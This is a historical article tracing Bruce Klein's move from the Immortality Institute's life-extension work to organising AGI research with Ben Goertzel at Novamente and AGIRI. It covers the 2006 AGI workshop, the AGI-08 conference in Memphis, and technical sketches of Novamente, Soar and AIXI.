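# Bruce Klein's move from the Immortality Institute to artificial general intelligence: Novamente, AGIRI and the first AGI conferences

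## Klein and the Immortality Institute before 2006

Bruce J. Klein founded the Immortality Institute, an online membership organisation that promotes radical life extension. He then went to work with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and became president of Goertzel's company Novamente. He also helped to organise a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AGI-08, the first in a series of conferences, held in Memphis in 2008. In his life-extension years, Klein was mainly an organiser who found people working on an unfashionable idea, put them in touch with one another and recorded what they said. His move to AGI is one example of how the field drew on the transhumanist movement for some of its organising.

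### Transhumanism, the Singularity and AGI

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities beyond present limits. In the early 2000s the World Transhumanist Association, an international body, published a long FAQ by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) and held a yearly conference called TransVision. Life extension was one of the movement's several interests.

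Another was the Singularity, a predicted period of very rapid change caused by machines more intelligent than people. The idea goes back to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), dated it to the 1970s in a talk that *Reason* (2007) reported; others date it to an article Vinge wrote for *Omni* in 1983. SIAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

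People used the word "singularity" in two slightly different ways. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the Singularity Institute's first bulletin, used it to mean the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human. The bulletin listed AI as one route, along with brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain finely enough to run it on a computer. The organisers of a Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 emphasised the pace of change instead. In their announcement, which the life-extension blog Fight Aging! quoted in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, they wrote that the coming period would transform everything "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". The mention of death partly explains why a blog about ageing research carried the news.

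Narrow AI does one specific task or works within one limited domain, such as chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to learn and reason across many domains, as people can. Goertzel spread the term but did not coin it, although Jim Rutt credits him with doing so at the start of their interview in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Goertzel himself has said that Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, suggested it to him in the early 2000s.

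People interested in the Singularity were already using the phrase before the 2006 workshop. In its May 2004 bulletin, the Singularity Institute announced that it meant to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence". But the wording had not settled. Two years later, Fight Aging! still used "general artificial intelligence", abbreviated GAI.

### The Immortality Institute

The institute's founding date is uncertain. It existed by January 2003, when Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Dr. Gavrilov* (2003) pointed readers to an article by Klein and called him director of the nonprofit. The following month, the newsletter of the Longevity Meme (2003), a related site, described him as the institute's "founder and driving force". Lifespan Research Institute's *Longecity.org*, a much later profile, lists Justin Loew as "Founding Director" without giving a year. Loew was an early colleague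 who also worked on the institute's 2004 book, and his title may refer to a seat on its first board. The 2003 notices were written much closer to the founding, and they support Klein as the founder.

The Immortality Institute's mission was "to conquer the blight of involuntary death". It wanted a world in which people would die only by choice or by accident. Denigma, a website on ageing research, lists the institute's tasks as keeping a store of reliable information, running an open public forum, supporting community projects, and providing facilities for an international community. The institute was a nonprofit registered in Alabama and had voting members. No membership figures are available for Klein's time.

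The institute's members knew its name was a liability. In the introduction to their 2004 book, they mention advice not to use the "D-word" in case it frightens people off, then use it anyway. But by January 2011 they had adopted a second name, LongeCity, for public purposes because "immortality" put off both the public and academics, according to Lifespan Research Institute.

Most of the institute's activity took place on its forum. *Visit The Immortality Institute*, a Fight Aging! blog post from the months before the book appeared, described the forum as "something of a watering hole" for volunteers and for younger organisations in the field. Members also used it to discuss projects that were not the institute's own, including TransVision 2004 and a possible Methuselah Fly Prize to go with the Methuselah Mouse Prize, an award for anti-ageing research.

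Much of the surviving information about Klein in these years comes from this one blogger, who writes under the name Reason (no relation to the magazine). He is a well-placed and friendly witness. A "Reason" is also listed among the editorial contributors to the institute's book, so his praise of its projects is partly that of an insider.

### *The Scientific Conquest of Death*

The Immortality Institute's book *The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2004) grew out of its online forum. Someone approached the institute about condensing the forum's debates into a book, and the members decided on a collection of essays because no single author could cover biology, nanotechnology, ethics and religion together. The essays came from an open call and invitations to established researchers, and a few were reprints. LibrosEnRed, a print-on-demand publisher in Buenos Aires, published the book, which ran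 to just under 300 pages. Klein was commissioning editor and held the rights to the arrangement and compilation, and Sebastian Sethe was editor in chief. The contributors waived payment, and the profits went to the institute.

Nine of the eighteen essays come under the heading of science, and most of those concern biology and medicine. Michael Rose, an evolutionary biologist, opens by claiming that ageing is not universal and that death rates in caged insects stop rising late in life. Aubrey de Grey sets out a strategy for what he calls a war on ageing. Three consecutive essays after that are not about biology, and they are the ones relevant to AI.

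Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, contributed "Human Body Version 2.0" to *The Scientific Conquest of Death*. It describes technology rebuilding the body piece by piece, starting with digestion, blood and the heart and in time reaching the brain. It also describes virtual worlds where people would meet others, real and simulated, through highly sensitive artificial skin. CBC Network, a bioethics organisation, gives a hostile but fairly detailed account of the piece in *Book Review The Scientific Conquest of Death* (2006).

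William Sims Bainbridge, then a deputy division director at the US National Science Foundation, had a more modest aim in "Progress Toward Cyberimmortality". He considered how to record a person's personality, feelings, likes and dislikes as digital information. The hope is that an archive of what makes someone unique would preserve something of that person. Such an archive would fall far short of survival in the usual sense, since a record of someone's preferences has no experiences. The editors evidently saw the gap, because in introducing the essay they go straight on to ask whether people could one day copy their "selves" onto a computer.

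They give that question to Marvin Minsky, who in 1959 had cofounded what became the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His essay, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", had appeared in *Scientific American* in 1994. According to the editors' summary, Minsky proposes that humankind will escape biological mortality and also expand in consciousness.

As the editors present them, all three essays treat the machine as a vessel, whether a better body, an archive, or a new home for a mind. AGI research has a different aim, which is to build a machine that does its own thinking. A person can be interested in both, as Minsky was, but a reader could want the first and care very little about the second.

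The collection also included doubters. Eric Rabkin, a professor of English, argued from literary history that a life without limits is no life at all, and another contributor questioned whether any computing device could have a proper sense of time. The reviewer for CBC Network credited the editors with including them but thought the ethical half of the book was a token gesture compared with the enthusiastic first half. He found the idea of purely voluntary death the most disturbing part of the book, which he expected to polarise readers more than convert them.

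### *Exploring Life Extension*

Klein's next project was a documentary. By late December 2004 he was posting previews, including an interview with Rose about his experiments on ageing in fruit flies, according to Fight Aging!'s *Immortality Institute Film* (2004). In May 2005 Klein visited the blog's author to film him, a visit described in Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein* (2005). By then Klein had been travelling "the length and breadth of the US" for months and had more than a hundred hours of tape.

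The Fight Aging! blogger thought the film worthwhile but was more interested in the people Klein was meeting. As chair of the institute, he was getting to know journalists, scientists, businessmen and community leaders, many of whom the blog's readers would know by name. Klein also told the blogger that much more was going on in the field than reached the blog. The blogger wrote that the obvious next step was to use these contacts to raise money for a prominent life-extension project in the institute's name, and suggested a research prize or a large media production, but not an AI project.

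Volunteers had put the finished film on Google Video by January 2006, and the institute offered a free DVD of a "beta cut". Fight Aging!'s *Exploring Life Extension* (2006) described the film as a much condensed summary of hundreds of hours of interviews and "a good first effort", and expressed the hope that more experienced editors would make a second version from the same tapes. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) put the number of interviews at 80. The film runs for an hour and three quarters, according to LearnOutLoud's *Exploring Life Extension*, so if it includes all 80, they average a little over a minute each.

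Several of Klein's subjects were prominent in organised transhumanism. IEET named de Grey, its fellow; James Hughes, its executive director; Martine Rothblatt, an adviser; and Michael LaTorra, a board member. None of the four was known for AI research, and neither was Rose. But these are only five of 80 names, and four were picked because they belonged to IEET, so Klein may have met AI researchers on his travels. LearnOutLoud's short description lists cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival), caloric restriction and transhumanism as the film's topics, but not AI.

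### AI and the Singularity at the institute

The forum did have members who cared about the Singularity. The evidence comes from outside the forum, in a comment under the April 2006 post about the Stanford summit. A reader, Kip Werking, had complained that the Singularity Institute's people were far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's advocacy director since 2004, asked Werking whether he had talked to "any of the Singularitarians on ImmInst" (the Immortality Institute). Anissimov wrote that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster and that they spent much of their time arguing that things were more likely to go wrong than right.

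Werking replied by asking why anyone would work to bring the Singularity closer if disaster was the likelier result. Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's executive director, answered that his organisation wanted to find out whether Friendly AI, meaning AI that would reliably act for people's benefit, was possible. He said it would build such an AI only if the research came out well. Werking then quoted the Singularity Institute's website, which gave its mission as accelerating the Singularity and didn't mention this condition. Emerson accepted that the quoted passages had given a wrong impression, and said that some of the website was four or five years out of date.

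In the 2004 bulletin, the Singularity Institute promised not to begin any project that might endanger humanity until it had proof that the net result would be good. It was also recruiting programmers for such a project and arguing that anyone who wanted to speed up the singularity should speed up AI. Anissimov's remark shows that some members of Klein's forum were worried about AI by the spring of 2006, but not how many there were or how the members argued among themselves.

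The two organisations also shared some people and events. Tyrone Pow designed the cover of *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, and the Singularity Institute thanked a volunteer of that name, very probably the same person, in its acknowledgements for March and April 2004. TransVision 2004 was a topic on Klein's forum. The Singularity Institute was a sponsor of the conference, and de Grey and Hughes both spoke there.

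Another argument linking life extension to AI did not depend on copying minds. In the same bulletin, Emerson reasoned that greater intelligence would make other hard problems easier, such as treating Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. Fight Aging! partly agreed. It described general AI as having little direct relevance to life extension in the near future, but predicted that tools for managing complexity would greatly speed up biotechnology, which was already struggling with the size of its datasets.

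It is unknown whether Klein found this persuasive at the time. No dated post, chat log or interview from before 2006 has been found in which he gives a view of AI or the Singularity, and the forum's archive is the most likely place to find one. The surviving evidence concerns lifespan. His January 2003 article, "This Wonderful Lengthening of Lifespan", covered past, present and future gains in human lifespan. When the website Betterhumans interviewed him that October, the notice in Fight Aging!, *Interview With Bruce J. Klein*, focused on education, public awareness and support for medical research, and mentioned only in passing that the institute's members were interested in "other technological advances". The essays he commissioned don't establish his own view, since the same book contains both Minsky's hopes for life beyond biology and Rabkin's case against living without limits.

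## Novamente, AGIRI and the 2006 workshop

### Klein's move to Goertzel's company

Klein was working with Goertzel by May 2006, when they held a workshop on AGI near Washington, DC. A year earlier he was still chair of the Immortality Institute and was travelling the country with a camera, so he probably made the move between those dates. No known statement from the time gives a date or reason for the move, or shows whether Klein left the chair before joining Goertzel or held both posts for a while.

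The earliest dated description of Klein's new job is in a footnote to a talk by Goertzel (2007), printed in a journal of Terasem, a transhumanist organisation. The footnote cites a reference website as it stood on 8 February 2007 and lists him as president of Novamente LLC and director of the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), the nonprofit that held the workshop. He may already have held either title for some time.

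Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, lists Goertzel as Novamente's chief science officer and acting CEO, and as chair of AGIRI. Novamente therefore had both a president and an acting chief executive, and AGIRI had both a director and a chair, so the titles alone don't show who decided what. Goertzel's thanks at the end of his talk help a little, because he mentioned Klein as the person "who helps me run Novamente" separately from the scientists and engineers who worked on the system. *Probabilistic Logic Based Reinforcement Learning of Simple Embodied Behaviors* (Goertzel, Heljakka and colleagues, 2007), which describes one of the company's main experiments, has nine authors, and Klein is not among them. He seems to have looked after the organisation while Goertzel looked after the design.

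We can only guess at Klein's reasons. He was good at finding people and, in the Fight Aging! blogger's view, well placed to raise money, which Goertzel badly needed. Goertzel also told his Terasem audience that successful AGI research would let people experiment with "notions of identity, immortality, and self-modification", which might well have appealed to a life-extension campaigner. But both points rest on Goertzel's needs and words, and Klein may have had a quite different reason.

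### Novamente's money and AGIRI

Goertzel founded Novamente in 2001. He had earlier founded Webmind, which had more than 120 people and also set out to build a thinking machine. According to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), Novamente had just over 20 staff, headquarters in Silicon Valley and a development office near Washington. Its past and current clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the US Centers for Disease Control and the Electric Sheep Company, a virtual-worlds business.

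Goertzel and his colleagues funded most of their AGI work by building commercial narrow AI products from pieces of their AGI design. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a December 2004 message to a mailing list on the Singularity, Goertzel (2004) called the revenue "minimal" and this way of funding AGI "*massively* too sluggish". He wanted a small team working only on AGI, and he expected large research grants only once the system did something exciting.

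In the same message he described AGIRI as "the nonprofit side of the Novamente project" and admitted that it hadn't been very active. His colleague David Hart had just appealed on AGIRI's behalf for $80,000 and for programmers, paid or volunteer. Hart described the purpose as pure AGI research, but in practice this was Novamente's research, with donors paying for it instead of clients. The money was for the project's next milestone, due by the end of 2005, which was a system that could control a figure in a simulated world, handle objects there and talk with others.

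The milestone slipped, and in his paper for the 2006 workshop Goertzel still placed language understanding in the next stage of the work. In the Terasem talk he said a working "artificial infant" was about a year away, given "a bit more funding". So by inviting the designers of rival systems to Maryland in 2006, AGIRI took on a much broader job than it had in 2004.

### The Novamente design

*Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel's chapter for the workshop proceedings, describes Novamente as it was at the time. The system kept its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, which the company called Atoms. A node could stand for a concept, a number, a procedure or something perceived, and a link for a relation between nodes. Each Atom carried a truth value with two parts, a probability and a weight of evidence. A coin that lands heads twice in four tosses and one that does so 500 times in 1,000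 have the same probability of heads, but there is much more evidence about the second, and a system that acts on its knowledge should be able to tell the two cases apart.

Four kinds of algorithm worked on this network, including Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), MOSES and pattern mining. PLN drew conclusions from uncertain premises. It could reason by deduction (cats are mammals and mammals are furry, so cats are furry), induction (cats are mammals and cats are furry, so perhaps mammals are furry) and abduction (Tom is furry and cats are furry, so perhaps Tom is a cat). Induction and abduction produce guesses, so the truth values matter. MOSES, which Moshe Looks developed in his doctoral thesis, evolved small programs and used probability to model what the good ones had in common. Pattern mining searched for combinations that recurred.

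An artificial economy decided what the system would attend to and what it would forget. Each Atom had a balance of long-term importance, *L*, which changed at every cycle roughly as follows:

$$L_{t+1} = L_t - r\,m + f\,n + w$$

Here *m* is the memory the Atom takes up, *r* is the rent on that memory, *n* is the number of times the system used the Atom in that cycle, *f* is the fee for each use, and *w* is any further reward. When memory ran short, the system would drop the Atoms with the lowest balances. It would use a second currency, for short-term importance, to choose which Atoms to work on at that moment.

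One small experiment shows what Goertzel hoped to get from combining these methods. MOSES learned from examples in a simulated world that nearness is transitive, so that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. The team then typed in English sentences to the effect that China is near Korea and somewhat near Pakistan, and a separate language program translated them into Atoms. PLN combined these with the learned rule and concluded that Korea is slightly near Pakistan. The "slightly" matters because nearness is only roughly transitive. Enough short steps will cross a continent, so a system without degrees of truth would conclude that everything is near everything else.

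By Goertzel's account, most readers of his draft book on Novamente were at least mildly impressed that anyone had worked out an AGI design in such detail, but he also met a good deal of scepticism that it would reach human-level intelligence. Some readers thought the design had too many parts that could go wrong. Goertzel agreed that it was complicated, but said he had found nothing simpler that looked workable. Others thought it needed a more powerful learning algorithm. He replied that if closer integration of the logic with the evolutionary learning let the system learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements, it would almost surely need no other algorithm. Eighteen months later, the system had not reached that point. Goertzel wrote in his workshop chapter that MOSES was "not yet fully integrated with PLN" and that the team had done little with complex programs.

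### Teaching the system to play fetch

The simulated world, AGISim, resembled a video game. Novamente controlled a small humanoid figure in it, and a human teacher controlled another. The team wanted the system to learn what infants learn "without cheating", meaning only from interacting with the teacher. They tried tag, matching words to objects, and a test from the psychologist Jean Piaget in which an adult hides a toy several times in one spot and then, in full view, in another. Young infants keep looking in the first spot. Of these tasks and others, the team described fetch in the most detail.

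To play fetch, the figure has to go to an object, pick it up and bring it back. A learner trying actions at random will almost never complete this sequence, so a teacher who rewards only a complete fetch will have almost nothing to reward. The Novamente team instead gave repeated partial rewards for getting part of the way, which a learner can build on. They reported this in the workshop proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel edited with the AI researcher Pei Wang.

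Goertzel described how the running system turned a reward into behaviour. Pattern mining found repeated combinations in the stream of data from AGISim. PLN then reasoned backwards from the goal to find what would probably achieve it. A further step turned this knowledge into a procedure, which another component carried out. Goertzel called the methods that guided PLN's reasoning "relatively crude" and the step from knowledge to procedure "simplistic".

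The team deliberately left out MOSES and the artificial economy to see what PLN could do by itself. This was worth testing because AI researchers tended to think of logic as a tool for abstract work such as proving theorems, and here it was learning to move a body. But without the other parts, the experiment could not test the main idea behind Novamente, that intelligence would come from all the parts working together. The results were also modest. Goertzel wrote that the system had managed fetch and the other tasks "in various cases", and he only conjectured that it would come to do them reliably. He thought it would need the missing parts to get past the level of an infant.

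Goertzel knew this was very far from his long-term goal, an artificial scientist that would read the internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. He hypothesized that a system able to hunt for Easter eggs with other players, in a robust and self-aware way, would already have every mechanism it needed for science. The egg hunt was still a thought experiment.

### The workshop in North Bethesda

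The AGIRI workshop took place on 20 and 21 May 2006 in North Bethesda, Maryland. Around 40 researchers attended, according to Wang's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, since updated). Goertzel wrote in the preface to the proceedings that general intelligence was now a fit subject for engineering as well as theory. An earlier collection he had co-edited, mostly written in 2002 and 2003, contained a lot of mathematics that assumed almost unlimited computing power. The proceedings included experiments, though many were Novamente's.

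In their introduction, Wang and Goertzel explained that by "general" they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that could already solve everything. They also answered objections, including that AGI was impossible, that it was too early to work on it, and that it was dangerous.

The word "intelligence" was no easier to define. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, also a chapter of the proceedings, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions, which they believed to be the largest such collection. They summarized intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition does not mention humans or brains, and it suits AGI well because it makes generality part of intelligence.

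Eric Baum was less sure that people meet this standard. He held that understanding a domain means having a compact mental program that solves its problems, and that such a program can work on new problems only because the domain has a simple structure to exploit. Because evolution gave people programs for the domains that nature posed, Baum suggested that human intelligence is not really general. His test case was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a warehouse, and he was writing software based on introspection about how he solved it.

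The contributors also disagreed about how to build an AGI. Goertzel held that designers must work out in detail how the whole system would behave before building its parts, and he thought projects that combined the best existing components from separate teams were unlikely to succeed. Another contributor believed that existing algorithms already showed most of the characteristics of human-level intelligence, though none showed all of them, so the task was to combine the algorithms. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the second contributor also proposed a common set of functions through which they would all run.

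A chapter on complex systems was more awkward for Goertzel. In such systems it can be virtually impossible to derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules its parts follow. If minds are like that, designers can't work out what a design will do by envisioning it carefully, and researchers should instead run systematic experiments on many candidate mechanisms. Goertzel could answer that he was doing experiments too, but fetch tested one component, and the dispute was about the behaviour of the whole system.

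The workshop's most useful product may have been a comparison that described four rival designs in roughly the same terms. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, which would host AGI-08 two years later, presented LIDA, a model of the mind built around a short cycle of perceiving, attending and acting. He suggested that other people could use LIDA's categories to describe their own systems. After the workshop, Goertzel wrote a list of simple questions based mostly on Franklin's framework. He answered them for Novamente, and Franklin answered them for LIDA. Wang answered them for NARS, a reasoning system designed to cope with too little knowledge and too few resources, and Alexei Samsonovich answered them for a design of his own. The book prints their answers unaltered. Nobody ran the four systems on a common task, so the comparison doesn't show which worked best,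 and the questions probably suited LIDA because most of them were based on it.

### The closing panels

The workshop ended with two panel discussions. The one on safety appears in the proceedings as *How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?*, by Yudkowsky, Medina and colleagues (2006). The speakers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of Friendly AI; Jeff Medina; the neuroscientist Karl Pribram; Ari Heljakka of the fetch experiment; Stephan Vladimir Bugaj; and Hugo de Garis, who evolved neural circuits in hardware in the hope of building artificial brains. De Garis had a much darker outlook than Yudkowsky. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) had predicted a war over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people.

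Neither of them was typical of AGI researchers. According to Wang, most of the field expects AGI to do more good than harm, and he thinks the open problems of safety are a reason to speed research up. The Singularity Institute had promised to wait for proof of a good outcome. Both sides still accepted that safety was a proper subject for the workshop.

*What are the bottlenecks, and how soon to AGI?* (Franklin, de Garis and colleagues, 2006) covered the other theme. The panel also included Goertzel, Wang, Baum, Steve Grand, Phil Goetz and Sam Adams, who led an AI project at IBM. A viewer later summarised the video in a blog post, *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*, without saying who had made which point. The panellists complained of too little funding and too few researchers. They also said that the field had no common vocabulary or agreed goal, and that too much of its work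 went into toy problems that would never convince an investor. Emergent systems were hard to build, they said, because nobody could test them bit by bit. They also mentioned awkward programming languages, which had been one of Goertzel's two great frustrations in 2004, along with money.

Some panellists expected AGI within ten years and others towards the end of the century. When someone asked whether the field had become a science yet, the only panellist to answer said that it had always been engineering. According to the blogger, the panellists did agree that progress would take more collaboration.

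### Academics, futurists and a forecast

LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, had already complained about the lack of collaboration. The post, published on the workshop's second day, also covered the previous week's Stanford summit. LaBlogga thought both events were seminal but saw people working in silos without shared terms, theorists with an "anti-action bias", and theory still dominating after decades. LaBlogga suggested open-source projects, a technology roadmap, and regular workshops with set problems, modelled on an engineering society's technical committees.

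Nobody replied under the post. The charge of isolation was fair, and the panellists more or less conceded it, although LaBlogga had aimed it mainly at the Singularity side. The charge of inaction is harder to sustain, because the panellists had spent years writing software; their difficulty was that it did so little yet. As for the remedies, Franklin and Goertzel's comparison was a start on shared terms, and regular meetings followed from 2008.

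Goertzel remembered the event much more warmly. In the Terasem talk he called it "probably the first large scale collision between academic AI guys and radical futurists", though only 40 people attended. He counted Franklin and Adams among the conservative academic and industry people, and Yudkowsky and de Garis among the visionaries. He was surprised by how small the gap between the two groups was. Many of the academics, he said, were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. The groups also overlapped, since de Garis was an associate professor at Utah State University.

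Klein had met futurists while filming and may have brought some of them in, but Goertzel had his own connections. He sent his 2004 message to SL4, a list Yudkowsky had founded. In the preface to the proceedings, Goertzel gave Klein "the lion's share of thanks" and wrote that without his "extraordinary vision and dedication" there would have been no workshop. He thanked Wang for helping with the scientific programme. Prefaces are usually generous, but Goertzel was specific here about who did what, and his account fits the other evidence that Klein's part was to organise.

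Goertzel told the Terasem audience that he expected a renaissance of research on AGI, or human-level intelligence, within the AI community "somewhere within the next 5 to 15 years, to be conservative". He gave the talk after the workshop but before 2007, which meant roughly 2011 to 2021. He was predicting what researchers would work on, and did not say that anyone would have built an AGI by then. His evidence was thin but concrete. Five years earlier the mainstream AI conferences had held no sessions on the subject, and now perhaps 50 people out of 2,000 at such a conference would want to discuss it. He thought that if someone announced just one moderate breakthrough, "people will jump all over it".

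## AGI-08 in Memphis, 2007 to 2008

### The calls for papers

In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 26 April 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08) would take place in Memphis in March 2008. He said it would be larger and more formal than the 2006 workshop, and he had "every hope it will be an historic occasion". Most of it would be technical, but anyone curious about AGI could come. The same day, Williams (2007), a member of the programme committee, also sent the call for papers (*CFP*) to an academic list on knowledge representation, so the organisers were inviting both Singularity enthusiasts and university researchers.

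The organisers particularly wanted papers about projects that were based on a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, had a concrete engineering plan for building that kind of intelligence into a computer, and had already produced some concrete results, whether practical or theoretical. A chess program would lack such a theory, and most philosophy of mind would lack an engineering plan. The organisers also welcomed good theoretical papers and projects at an earlier stage. Authors could submit a 12-page full paper or a five-page position statement, and anonymous reviewers would judge the submissions.

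The first deadline was 30 September. On 5 September Klein (2007), in *CFP*, circulated a new version of the call that extended it to 15 October without giving a reason. The organisers may simply have wanted more papers, though deadlines are often extended because too few have come in. The editors of the proceedings later wrote that the response had been even stronger than they expected.

### Organisers and sponsors

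Six people organised the conference: Stan Franklin, Sidney D'Mello and Lee McCauley of the University of Memphis, Goertzel and Klein of Novamente, and Pei Wang of Temple University. Goertzel wrote in his announcement that he, Wang and Klein were "among the co-chairs", but the formal list at the end of the message shows Franklin as the only chair of the organising committee. Goertzel and Wang co-chaired the 40-member programme committee, which was responsible for the papers and did not include Klein.

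Klein sent the September call from his Novamente address with a short covering note asking people to share it with colleagues. The call itself ends with Franklin's name. This made sense, since a professor's signature would carry more weight with academics than that of a company president from the life-extension movement. Every organiser except Klein has a talk, a panel or a session to chair on the AGI-08 programme, so he evidently did his work before the conference or behind the scenes.

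Klein listed the sponsors as AGIRI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the University of Memphis, the university's FedEx Institute of Technology and Institute for Intelligent Systems, and "Atlantis Blue & Novamente". His list gives no amounts of money. The university hosted the conference in Memphis and supplied half the organising committee. The room was a steep lecture theatre at the FedEx Institute called The Zone, with a microphone and a small screen at each of its 194 seats. In notes on Flickr's *All Photos Tagged artificialgeneralintelligence*, an attendee quoted a trade magazine's claim that only the United Nations General Assembly had a larger installation of that kind.

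The September call described the conference as held "in cooperation with AAAI", the main scientific society for AI research. The April version did not include that phrase. Whether or not AAAI gave any money, its name was useful to people who complained that mainstream AI conferences had long ignored their subject.

### The meeting

AGI-08 ran from 1 to 3 March 2008. A press text, reposted on a blog as *Taking A.I. To The Next Level* (2008), advertised 100 AI researchers, "mostly PhD scientists from university and corporate labs". Steve Omohundro, who spoke at the conference, said in a talk later that month that about 130 people had attended. He posted the talk on the same page as *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009). Both figures are more than double the attendance at the 2006 workshop.

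The AGI-08 website gives the number of accepted papers as 49 but lists 50: 32 full papers, nine position statements and nine workshop papers. Ronald Arkin described how to build ethical limits into military robots, and Alexei Samsonovich presented a tutoring system. Leslie Smith asked whether even single-celled animals show general intelligence, since they cope with a changing environment. Other papers covered logic, language, learning and models of the brain. Most sessions ended with the speakers taking questions together as a panel.

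Goertzel opened the conference with a review of the field. According to the attendee's notes on Flickr, he complained that narrow AI dominated both universities and industry, and gave examples of its limits. Deep Blue could beat people at chess, but not if the rules changed. The robot cars in the US military's Grand Challenge were a great advance, but they could not learn to drive a boat. He then listed what researchers already had, including fast computers, usable virtual worlds, a basic understanding of human thought, and a theory of general intelligence for machines with vast computing power. One of his slides read "Hardware is not the problem". This looks doubtful now, because much of the later progress in AI came from far more computing power.

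The organisers had also promised in April to discuss founding an organisation for AGI research. They did so in Memphis, where Franklin chaired a panel on "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance" with Wang, Goertzel and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger.

### Soar, AIXI and virtual pets

Three of the talks show how differently people at the conference approached the same goal.

John Laird, of the University of Michigan, had the longest-running project. His system, Soar, had gone through eight major versions since 1982. It is a cognitive architecture, the machinery of memory and processing that stays the same whatever task a system is doing. Laird (2008) explained in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar kept its long-term knowledge as rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". In each cycle, Soar took in what it perceived, and some of its rules drew conclusions from this, such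 as that an object was within reach. Other rules proposed actions, called operators, and compared them. A fixed procedure then chose one, and further rules carried it out.

When the rules could not select an operator, Soar treated the impasse as a new problem and ran the same cycle on it. If it found an answer, a mechanism called chunking stored the result as a new rule, so that Soar could act at once the next time. This is a rather elegant account of how practice turns effort into habit, but Laird had come to think it left out too much.

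His paper describes what his group had added to Soar. Reinforcement learning adjusted numerical preferences for operators according to the rewards that followed. Appraisals of a situation, such as whether it was good for the system's goals and whether the system could change it, produced something like emotion, whose intensity served as a reward and sped up learning. Soar also gained a memory for facts, a memory for its own past experiences, and visual imagery. Imagery let it solve some spatial problems orders of magnitude faster and work out which capital letters are symmetrical about a vertical line. To show why a memory of experiences matters, Laird asked readers to imagine the life of an amnesiac and cited the film *Memento*.

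Laird's group had built all the parts and run each with the older Soar, but it had no single system that ran them all. Novamente had the same problem. Laird also blamed his field for studying mostly short laboratory tasks, in which a system has little need for emotion or a personal history. The Soar group was still publishing in 2026.

Sergey Pankov, of Florida State University, started from a mathematical ideal. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is a definition of the best possible agent in an unknown environment. It treats every computer program that would have produced the agent's observations so far as a possible description of its world, and gives shorter programs more weight. If *q* is such a program, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *V*(*q*, π) is the total reward the agent would collect by following a plan π in that world, then AIXI follows the plan

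$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V(q,\pi)$$

A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, which is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations. Pankov's summary was "Control Theory + Solomonoff Induction = AIXI", which an attendee copied down in *AIXI Overview* on Flickr. Solomonoff induction is used to weight the programs, and control theory is used to choose actions.

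No computer can calculate the sum, because there are infinitely many programs, some never finish, and no general method can identify all of those that don't. Pankov proposed drawing a random sample of programs instead, favouring shorter ones, and planning with those. He intended the method for realistic problems and limited computing power. In 2010, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, by Veness, Ng and colleagues, still described it as an open question whether AIXI could lead to practical algorithms, and presented its own as the answer. AIXI easily met the organisers' first condition, a theory of intelligence as a whole, but an engineering plan was harder to produce.

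Goertzel and seven co-authors presented a more commercial project in Memphis, a method for teaching virtual pets. According to HowStuffWorks, Novamente and the Electric Sheep Company had announced in September 2007 that they would make pets for virtual worlds such as Second Life, which would get smarter as their owners played with them. In the method presented in Memphis, the owner demonstrates a trick, rewards or scolds the pet for its attempts, and corrects it while it is moving.

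Inside the software, each attempt is a small program that controls the pet. The learning algorithm generates candidate programs and uses the owner's demonstrations to estimate how good each one is. This lets it discard many bad candidates before the pet tries anything, so the owner doesn't have to sit through thousands of failures. The owner then judges the pet's actual attempts by giving rewards. The team could switch between two learning algorithms: simple hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the improvements, and a probabilistic form of evolution.

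The fetch experiment had relied on a teacher's rewards, so demonstrations were a practical improvement. They also suited the business, because customers would teach the pets for free. But teaching a pet tricks is far from general intelligence, and the case for it as a step toward it depended on Goertzel's belief that the same methods would extend to language and eventually much further.

### The workshop on social and ethical implications

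A workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AGI followed the main conference on 3 March. The organisers complained on the AGI-08 workshop page that earlier futurist meetings had not always been fully informed about the science. They wanted a discussion that took account of what AGI researchers could actually do. Holding it straight after three days of technical talks, with many of the same people, made this easier. In AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, the following year's organisers called the workshop "very successful" and extended it to a full day.

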